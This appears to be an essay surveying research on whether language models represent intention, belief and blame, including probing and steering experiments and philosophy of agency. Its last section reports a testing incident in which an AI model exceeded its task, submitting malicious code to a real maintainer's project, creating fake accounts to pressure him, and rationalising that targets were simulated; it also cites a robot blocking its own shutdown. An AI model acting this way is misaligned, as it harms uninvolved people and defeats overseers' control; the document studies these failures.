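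The last criterion is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly calls the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if a hidden state can represent a noun as a verb. *Representation in large language models* omits this criterion.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need to include it. It also objects to Harding's tying representation to a task. On her account, a state might represent the general's ignorance when the model judges blame but not when it summarises the story.

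Use is the hardest criterion to test. Harding tests for it by removing the information from the hidden state, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. But one hidden state encodes many facts, so removing "he knew" may also damage "he was in command". Raimondi and colleagues, studying the side-effect asymmetry, copied in a whole layer from another model, which replaces all of those facts at once. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that probes can't establish use either.

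*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for when a model's hidden state counts as the model's own belief, for example that Paris is in France. Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond to Harding's requirements of information and use. The third, coherence, means that the belief read from the state should stay the same when the claim is reworded and should fit with related claims, so a model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that it isn't. The fourth, uniformity, means that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants.

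These additions respond to a failure in earlier probes, which seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true but had been trained on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. A probe for intention could fail in the same way, so it should give the same result for "he did it on purpose" and "it was no accident", and work in a story about a food allergy as well as one about artillery.

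### How far the verdicts match

Yu and colleagues applied this kind of test to responsibility and blame in October 2026. They first measured how well models' judgments match people's. Their benchmark has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, each asking whether one person's responsibility or blame is high, medium, low or none. About five-eighths come from constructed stories like the artillery accident, and the rest come from rewritten posts to a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong.

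The human answers came from two social psychologists, who agreed on 86.8 per cent of the original 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues dropped the rest, so the benchmark leaves out many cases people would argue about.

Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 did best, giving exactly the same answer as the psychologists 58 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would score about 41 per cent on responsibility and 31 per cent on blame. Grok-4.3's rankings of the people within each story had an average correlation of 0.627 with the psychologists' rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did worst on stories in which one person supervises another, such as a parent and a child, where its responsibility rankings had a correlation of only 0.23 with the psychologists'. The correlation was 0.32 in stories about chains of command and 0.67 in stories without a hierarchy.

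Larger open models generally did better than smaller ones. Most of the commercial models were cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models would probably score higher.

The benchmark also shows that a matching verdict proves little. Yu and colleagues trained mBERT, a small older model, to sort the stories into the four answers. The model produces no written reasoning and has nothing like a theory of blame.

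| Exact agreement | Reddit: responsibility | Reddit: blame | No hierarchy: responsibility | No hierarchy: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 66.6% | 60.3% | 51.8% | 61.5% |
| mBERT | 60.5% | 62.9% | 35.7% | 19.3% |
| Most common answer | 51.2% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 26.0% |

mBERT did slightly better than Grok-4.3 at judging blame in the Reddit stories. It had the advantage of training on similar stories with their answers, and its result suggests that the wording of a quarrel reveals a good deal about the verdict. In the constructed stories, which repeat the same event but vary who knew or intended what, mBERT did no better than always giving the most common answer.

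Yu and colleagues wrote a simple program that received the correct facts about each agent and combined them using a rule from attribution theory. It matched the psychologists' answers on 47 per cent of the blame questions and 34 per cent of the responsibility questions. A model could therefore represent everything the theory mentions and still give different answers from people because it weighs the facts differently.

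### Reading five facts about an agent

Yu and colleagues next studied the hidden states of five open models with one to eight billion parameters. They asked each model to reason step by step and recorded its hidden state just before it wrote its answer. They then trained separate probes to predict from these states whether the agent acted deliberately (intention), acted freely (voluntariness), could foresee the harm (foreknowledge), could prevent it (controllability) and had a duty to do so (obligation).

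Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with scores approaching 90 per cent in the three larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). Guessing would score 50 per cent. Foreknowledge was harder to read, and scores for the other two notions varied more from model to model.

For the constructed stories, Yu and colleagues always tested a probe on a type of event absent from its training data. For example, a probe trained on accidents in traffic, at work and in the laboratory had to detect intention in a military strike. This is a fair test of uniformity and prevents a probe from succeeding just by memorizing a plot.

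They also ran three comparisons. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 50 per cent, so the method doesn't produce high scores when there is no real pattern to learn. Reducing each hidden state to 64 numbers generally lowered the scores. The most useful comparison replaced the hidden states with counts of short strings of letters in the story, to test whether the probes might only be picking up wording. In the three larger models, the hidden states did better than the counts at most layers, but in the two smallest they didn't do so consistently.

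Counting letters can't rule out every shortcut, though. In all the constructed stories, an agent's role fixes whether they have a duty to prevent the harm. A probe could score well on obligation by detecting that someone is a supervisor or a parent, even if the model has no notion of duty. Leaving out one type of event doesn't prevent this, because supervisors appear in the laboratory as well as in the office. The evidence for intention is better, since in most of the stories intention could vary while the role stayed the same.

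### Pushing the verdict up or down

Yu and colleagues changed the hidden states to test whether the models use this information. A probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, such as how likely it is that the act was deliberate. The weights also define a direction, and moving the hidden state in that direction raises the score.

The five directions overlap, so moving a hidden state along one could also change the reading of another. Yu and colleagues therefore subtracted from each direction the part that a combination of the other four could produce. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the directions were (3, 4) for intention and (2, 0) for foreknowledge. The part of the intention direction that lies along the foreknowledge direction is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1.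 Moving the state along (0, 1) changes the reading of intention but not of foreknowledge.

The edit itself is a simple sum:

new state = old state ± 8 × direction

A plus sign strengthens the fact and a minus sign weakens it. The model then chooses one of the four answers. All the stories end badly, so attribution theory predicts that strengthening any of the five facts will tend to raise the verdict and weakening it will tend to lower it. If the model originally answered "low" or "medium", the question counts as a success only if both edits move the answer in the predicted direction. If it originally answered "none" or "high", the answer can move in only one direction. An answer that doesn't move counts as a failure.

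Yu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of five models, five facts and two kinds of verdict at each depth in the network. A combination passed if they could show statistically that more than half of its questions were successes in each of three comparisons: with the unedited answer, with an equally large push in a random direction, and with a push along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The last two comparisons guard against the possibility that any large enough push would move the answer.

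The best results came 60 per cent of the way through the layers, where 33 of the 50 combinations passed, compared with six at 20 per cent and nine at the final layer. At 60 per cent depth, intention and obligation passed in every model for both kinds of verdict, accounting for 20 of the 33. The other three facts passed in 13 of 30 combinations, and controllability did worst overall.

Foreknowledge passed the test for both responsibility and blame in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models. The Qwen result is odd because "I didn't know" is an excuse, and according to the Path Model and similar theories, foreknowledge should affect blame at least as much as responsibility. However, the test is strict, so failing it doesn't prove that a model ignores what the agent knew.

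### A direction that only means "high"

A simpler explanation for many of these passes is that the probes found a direction that just means "answer high", which would pass for all five facts because each is supposed to raise the verdict. The probes read the model's state just before it answers, and that state must contain information about the answer. If models tend to answer "high" when an act is deliberate, a probe for intention may partly be reading the coming verdict. Subtracting the other four directions should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The random and shuffled directions don't rule this out, because neither would be expected to point towards "high".

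Llama-3.2-1B illustrates this worry. Across the four ways of asking, it matched the psychologists on about 14 per cent of responsibility questions and 16 per cent of blame questions, while random guessing among the four answers would match about 25 per cent. Its rankings of the people in a story were also almost unrelated to the psychologists' rankings. Yet the edits for intention and obligation passed in this model, as they did in the others. They moved its verdicts up and down as predicted, even though those verdicts had little to do with what anyone in the story had done.

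Yu and colleagues have some evidence against the simpler explanation. They also trained probes on the last word of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and these did slightly better on average (73.8 against 71.1 per cent). So the information is already present before the model starts writing its reasoning. But edits at that earlier point, whose effects have to last through all the reasoning that follows, changed the final verdict less reliably, and mostly in the Llama models.

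Asking the model a different question would distinguish between the explanations. If pushing along the intention direction changes the answer to "Did he do it deliberately?" but not to "Did he have a duty to prevent it?", the direction represents something more specific than a harsh verdict. Harding's criterion also calls for removing the information and checking whether the model's verdicts get worse, whereas Yu and colleagues checked whether pushing along the direction changes them.

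The experiments test only action-intention, so even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the models represent the difference between the platoon leader and an officer who shelled A to injure the workers.

### What Noor believes and what is true

Researchers have studied beliefs in more detail. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories with two versions. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and the researchers tested whether probes could read from the model both whether Noor believes the statement and whether it is true.

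Zhu and colleagues probed attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier words to later ones. In Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, they could predict from many heads whether the statement was true. Most heads carried no information about what Noor believed, but from a small group in the middle layers they could predict her belief with over 80 per cent accuracy. They call the truth of the statement the model's own belief. A more cautious description is that the model distinguishes what has happened in the story from what a character thinks has happened.

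They then shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads in various directions and asked the model what Noor believes. The table shows how often the model answered correctly, and how often it did so for both versions of the same story.

| Push | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
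| Towards "Noor believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "Noor believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Probes could read Noor's belief from those heads, but pushing towards "Noor believes it" did nothing useful, so this result doesn't show that the model uses the information. Pushing along a direction that contrasts Noor's belief with the facts worked best. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's strong signal about what is true otherwise masks the weaker one about Noor. The same direction also helped when the question was what Noor would do next, so its effect isn't limited to one wording of the question.

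The result for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, is less impressive. The best push raised its score from 47 to 74 per cent when the character missed the change, but lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent when the character saw the change. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The push may simply have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to say that people are mistaken.

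### How a model finds the right drink

Pushing a model's activations along a direction can show that the direction matters without explaining how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces those steps in Llama-3-70B, which is about ten times the size of Mistral-7B. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes is in the container she filled.

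The model seems to give each character, container and drink a tag for its place in the story, first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags of the person and the container that go with it. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model carries their tags to the end of the question and looks back for the drink stored with matching tags. This gives it the tag "second drink". It then looks back again for the word with that tag and answers "coffee".

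Prakash and colleagues tested this by running the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so that the correct answer is "tea". They then copied the hidden state at the end of that question into the original run. Copying it from a late layer made the model answer "tea", as expected, but copying it from somewhat earlier layers made it answer "beer".

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, but the tags predict it, because the copied state contained only the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. It is hard to see why the model would give this answer if it were just matching Carla's name with a likely drink.

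The model forms another link between Bob and Carla when a story says that Bob can see what Carla does. When Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden states for that sentence into a model that had answered "unknown" about Bob's belief, the model gave the answer Bob would have known from watching Carla.

They found similar steps in Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model they examined, and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The steps also appeared in the set of stories that includes Noor's. But each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results explain its successes but not its failures. The main stories also state outright who can see whom, so a model that looks up Carla's drink this way might still fail to infer that Mary can't see mould inside a closed tin.

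### Which notions meet which criteria

The table applies Harding's criteria to these experiments. "Partly" means that the results suggest a criterion is met but have another plausible explanation, or that they hold only in some models.

| Notion | Carries the information | Uses it | Can get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a character believes | Yes | Yes, in simple stories | Yes |
| Whether an act was deliberate | Yes | Partly | Partly |
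| Whether the agent had a duty | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Whether the agent could foresee the harm | Yes, but less clearly | Partly | Partly |
| Whether the agent acted freely | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Whether the agent could prevent the harm | Partly | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Whether the agent wanted the outcome | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence of misrepresentation is strongest for beliefs, because copying a tag makes the model attribute a particular false belief to Carla, and the researchers can predict which one. If the model gives a higher verdict after being pushed towards "deliberate", that is weaker evidence, because the verdict might rise for other reasons.

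The artillery story could be used to combine the two lines of research. If a model stores who knew about the workers the same way it stores who poured the coffee, researchers could swap the stored tags between the general and the platoon leader without changing the rest of the story. A model that judges them by what they knew should then blame the general more and the platoon leader less. A direction that only represents "high" would shift both verdicts the same way.

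## Whether understanding agency requires being an agent

A model that blamed the general and the platoon leader according to what each knew would judge them much as a fair court does. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood its verdict, because it had never done anything, wanted anything or resented anyone. They have argued this separately for causes, intentions and responsibility.

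### Learning about causes by acting

Roderick Chisholm suggested that people may get the idea of a cause from their own power to act. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a theory on this link. In his theory, saying that an open window caused a room to cool means roughly that someone could cool the room by opening the window. Creatures that only watched windows and thermometers might notice that one change regularly follows another, but they couldn't tell a cause from a coincidence.

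In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed this into the agency theory of causation, which holds that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. An obvious objection is that this is circular, because "bringing about" already means causing. They answered that causation is like colour. People learn what looks red by seeing red things, without needing a definition, and they learn what bringing something about is from the experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price explains that "experience" here means having done something rather than having watched it, as when a school advertises for someone with teaching experience.

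The theory has more trouble with causes that nobody controls, such as the earth's movement round the sun, which causes the seasons. Menzies and Price replied that people extend the idea of causation to these cases because they resemble ones people can control, but Woodward objected that judging which resemblances matter already requires causal knowledge. The theory also has trouble with token causation, in which one particular event causes another. If Billy never misses and is about to throw at a bottle, Suzy's throwing first doesn't make the bottle more likely to break, even though her throw breaks it.

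Woodward also links causation to changing things, but his account doesn't require an agent. One thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, where an intervention is any change to the first that affects the second only through the first. A faulty latch that lets the window swing open is an intervention on the window, even though nobody acts. A fire alarm that opens the window and also switches off the heating isn't one, because switching off the heating cools the room separately.

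Price now thinks the theory should explain how creatures like us came to talk about causes, rather than define causation. This makes the theory more plausible but weakens it as an argument about machines, since something else might acquire the idea of a cause differently from the way people did. A person born blind can know which fruits are red and why drivers stop at red lights. If the comparison with colour holds, a system that had never acted could know a great deal about causes and still lack something that people have.

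### Using one's own mind as the model

In 1986, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed that people understand other minds by simulation. To predict the platoon leader, an observer pretends to have his orders, his map and his impatience, decides what to do, and then attributes the decision to him instead of acting on it. On the rival view, people apply a theory, a set of generalisations about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, much as a mechanic applies what she knows about engines. If simulation theory is right, a system with no desires or decisions of its own lacks what it would need to simulate an agent.

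Simulation explains some characteristic mistakes. People who choose the largest block on the table, forgetting that the director can't see it, seem to have included their own knowledge when simulating the director's perspective. Other evidence fits the rival view. Infants apparently expect an arm to take the efficient route even when it would have to bend in a way no arm can, so they can't be relying only on what they could do themselves.

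Inverse planning fits either view. An observer who runs a planner backwards might be using the same planner they use for their own decisions, which would be simulation. But the program that Baker and colleagues wrote does the same calculation for each possible goal without having any goals, and its estimates match people's closely. A simulation theorist could answer that the program predicts the aliens without understanding them, but would then have to explain what understanding adds.

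Elizabeth Anscombe thought that agents know what they are doing in a way that no observer can. In her example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows and records everything he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The shopper's knowledge guides his actions, so he doesn't have to watch himself to find out what he is doing.

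In pretraining, a language model is like the detective, because any mismatch between its predictions and the text is an error in the predictions. An AI system that writes a plan and then carries it out seems closer to the shopper, because when its actions differ from the plan, it often changes its actions. But it may learn its own plan by reading it back, as a detective could learn the shopper's plan by reading a stolen list.

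However, Anscombe's point concerns knowledge of one's own acts. A judge lacks this kind of knowledge of what the defendant did, and nobody thinks this disqualifies her. The claim that she must have such knowledge of her own acts to judge someone else's needs a further premise, such as the simulation theorist's claim that people know other minds by way of their own.

### Taking part in blame

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made participation central to responsibility in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson argued that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes are responses to the good or ill will people show one another, and that holding someone responsible means being open to these attitudes towards them. Excuses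 work by showing that there was no ill will. Towards someone in the grip of a delusion, people may instead take what he called the objective attitude and treat the person as a problem to manage or cure.

On this view, a system that sorts accidents into high, medium and low blame has learned the results of the practice without taking part in it. One could reply that an anthropologist can learn exactly when members of another society take offence at remarks that would never offend her, but she has taken offence at other things. Every human outsider has had some such attitudes, so machines may be the first test of whether it is possible to judge responsibility well without any.

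Strawson's argument is also more about who can blame than about who can predict blame. A model does not need to feel resentment to tell a lawyer that a jury will judge the platoon leader harshly. That does not settle whether the model itself can blame him, or whether its saying so would mean anything to him.

### What a passive learner can pick up

Judea Pearl, who helped create the structural equations used for Suzy and Billy, has made a practical version of the argument about causes. He has argued that a system that only finds patterns in data can't reason about actions and experiments. Observation alone usually can't establish whether one thing causes another or something else causes both. Language models learn mainly from text that others have produced, so this limit would seem to apply to them.

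In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with an artificial system of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every round. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to raise a target variable as high as possible. During training, the learner only learned to predict the expert's actions and never acted itself.

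D never affected E in the training rounds, even indirectly. In the test rounds, where the learner could act for itself, D was among the strongest influences on E. The learner carried out the experiments, found the new link and used it, scoring close to the maximum. Its choices were also closer to the best strategy than to shortcuts such as repeating whichever move had given the highest value before. It had therefore learned how to find out what causes what, as well as the particular causes in its training data.

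Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. They described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, but didn't reveal which of these properties determined the reward. The model could alter an object to make it the odd one out in some property and see whether choosing it earned the reward. After four worked examples in which the reward always depended on one of two properties, the model could discover that it now depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

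Part of the explanation is that text contains many reports of people trying things and saying what happened, and the result of an experiment is still evidence about causes when someone only reads about it. This is a strong but limited reply to the claim that a system must have acted to learn how causes work. The learner copied a strategy from an expert that did act, and it had to act during the test to discover anything new. The causal systems in the experiments were also small and had no loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that learning by acting will generally work better.

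### What a capable agent must know

A theorem approaches the connection from the other side, by asking what an agent has to know if it copes well with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees part of its surroundings, makes a choice and gets a score. Its regret, written δ, is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible:

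expected score ≥ best possible expected score − δ

Suppose someone can change any variable in an agent's surroundings, for instance by fixing its value or adding a constant to it, and can also choose between such changes at random. If the agent is told about each change and always keeps its regret below δ, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what in those surroundings. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and it is zero when δ is zero.

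A simple case shows how choices can reveal a cause. A medical program guesses whether a patient has a rash and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We want to know q, the probability that a certain drug causes a rash. We tell the program that a fraction p of the patients on a ward have had something that makes a rash impossible, and that the rest have had the drug. The chance that a patient has a rash is then (1 − p) × q, and a program with no regret will guess "rash" only while this is above 0.5. If it switches to "no rash" when p reaches 0.375, then

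q = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

The program's guesses show that it has the right answer about the drug, even though nobody asked it about the drug. The full proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole map.

The theorem assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the things its score depends on. This is true of diagnosis but not treatment, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like treatment. The theorem also assumes that the best choice depends on how the surroundings behave. It doesn't cover a few finely balanced environments, because some variables in them never affect the expected score. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the map.

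*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. These agents must also have learned a model of how the environment works, but an agent that considers only the immediate result of each action does not need one.

These results concern what good agents must know, so they don't imply that only agents can know it. They also concern only information, so they can't establish that a hidden state meets the criteria for representing a cause. For responsibility, they suggest testing whether a program can predict a jury's verdicts accurately however researchers vary what each person knew and wanted. A program that passed would have to encode how knowledge and desire affect blame. Models whose moral judgments change with the labels on the answers are some way from passing this test.

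### Testing a machine for intentions

Whether today's AI systems are agents depends partly on whether they intend anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's counterfactual definition of intention to them. Informally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action guaranteed the same outcome.

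In one example, a robot stops people from switching it off so that it can fetch coffee. It intends to stop them, because it wouldn't do so if something else were sure to keep it running.

Researchers can't trust what a robot says it values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour. It tests whether the system acts differently when researchers guarantee the outcome. The table gives results for GPT-4 and for programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin.

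| System | What the researchers guaranteed | What it did | Did it intend that outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun player trained with the coin always at the far end | The coin, by putting it right in front | Still ran to the far end | No |
| CoinRun player trained with the coin in many places | The coin, in the same way | No longer ran to the far end | Yes |
| GPT-4, advising someone who may be having a heart attack | An ambulance is on its way | Advised aspirin instead of urging an emergency call | Yes |
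| GPT-4, told to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting | Yes |
| GPT-4, told to make the user say "banana" | The user says "apple" | Kept hinting | No |

The first player had seemed to want the coin because in training the coin was at the far end. Changing the surroundings separates the two goals, as a gap in the wall did for people watching the aliens in the maze.

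Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with explosives until the user mentioned them, or the mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the system always acts optimally, whatever changes. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet this condition.

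Other researchers measure how goal-directed a system is as a matter of degree. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024 that uses the same kind of choice rule as inverse planning. It asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between door A and door B. If they always choose A, assuming that they want A improves the prediction by 1 bit, the most that is possible with two options. If they choose A 88 per cent of the time, the gain is

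0.88 × log₂(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12/0.5) ≈ 0.47

The score is 0 if they choose each door half the time. A clockwork toy that can only roll left would also score 1 as long as A stayed on the left, so a high score means little until someone swaps the doors.

In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues instead compared how well language models did on a whole task with how well their skill at its parts should have let them do. Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed, meaning they didn't use all their ability. The study tested models older than the current generation, which often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

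### Real wants, played parts and missing stakes

People can disagree about whether a system that passes such tests wants anything. According to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationist. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the approach to ChatGPT by asking which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of its behaviour. For an interpretationist, measurements of goal-directedness are evidence about agency itself, and if a set of beliefs and desires fits a system's behaviour well enough, no fact about its internal workings could show that it lacks them.

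The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more cautious. Ward and colleagues cite his warning against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". In 2023, he and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Their example was the game of twenty questions, in which a person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may play the character of someone who has chosen an object without the underlying model having chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game, it can name a different object each time, all of which fit its earlier replies.

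The role-play view usefully explains why a model's account of itself can change from one conversation to the next. It is less reassuring about actions, because a model that plays a hacker and has internet access can break into real computers. The view may also differ less from interpretationism than it appears to, since a model that played one part consistently enough would satisfy Dennett's condition.

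Some sceptics argue that understanding requires more than a pattern of behaviour, and that it also takes contact with the world through a body. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a clever octopus listening in on a cable between two islands could learn to imitate the islanders' messages, but could not help an islander who needed advice on fighting off a bear. Their objection applies best to models that receive only text. Many systems now also receive images or the results of programs they run, though few have bodies.

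Others think that understanding agency requires having something at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "computers don't give a damn", and someone who agrees will doubt that a system can grasp why the injured workers matter if nothing could matter to it. Still others, such as John Searle, tie real mental states to consciousness. There is no agreed test for stakes or consciousness, and both seem more relevant to whether a system can deserve blame than to whether it can tell who does. People already treat AI as a cause and blame it, but Strawson's account suggests why blaming it may be a mistake. Resentment makes sense towards something that could have shown good will. If a system has no stake in how people treat it or how it treats them, people may only be able to manage it.

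### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

An incident in July 2026 shows why the distinction between judging and acting matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

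During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief led to the attack. Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating responses from the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

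With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task, but its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The number fell to 3 in 25 only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack.

The same gap appeared in five other models, although its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, never attacked, but it was also more likely to suspect a test. The evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises and relies on the models' written accounts of their reasoning, which may not be accurate.

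Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't show that it has no grasp of responsibility, since people who know what "wrong" means still knowingly do things they judge to be wrong. The chairman who doesn't care about the environment understands what his programme will do to it, and Mythos 5 may have been in a similar position. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it presumably intended to get its code accepted as a means to the protected data, while any harm to the maintainer was a side effect. Researchers could check this by giving it the data and seeing whether it stopped trying to get the code accepted.

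The model also offered excuses. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. "Nobody real will get hurt" would be a good excuse if it were true, so the model's arguments suggest some knowledge of what needs excusing, but the model may only have learned that such remarks tend to accompany such actions.

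The experiment does show that a model can reach a correct verdict without acting on it. Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit ban, so it could act on what it read in the summary. But it failed to get from "this is a real person" to "so I shouldn't attack". For Strawson, resentment and gratitude respond to people's regard for others, so this step matters most. Tests that only ask models for verdicts on stories can't detect when it is missing.

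A role-play theorist might say that the model plays a careful adviser when someone questions it and a determined hacker when it has a network to break into. An interpretationist would look for one set of desires that explains both behaviors, perhaps a strong desire to finish the task and a weak one to avoid harm. On either reading, a model can have the concept of responsibility without being guided by it.

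In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had found supported this. Acting seems to have made its judgment worse in this case, whereas theories that derive understanding from action give reason to hope that models will grasp responsibility better as they do more.
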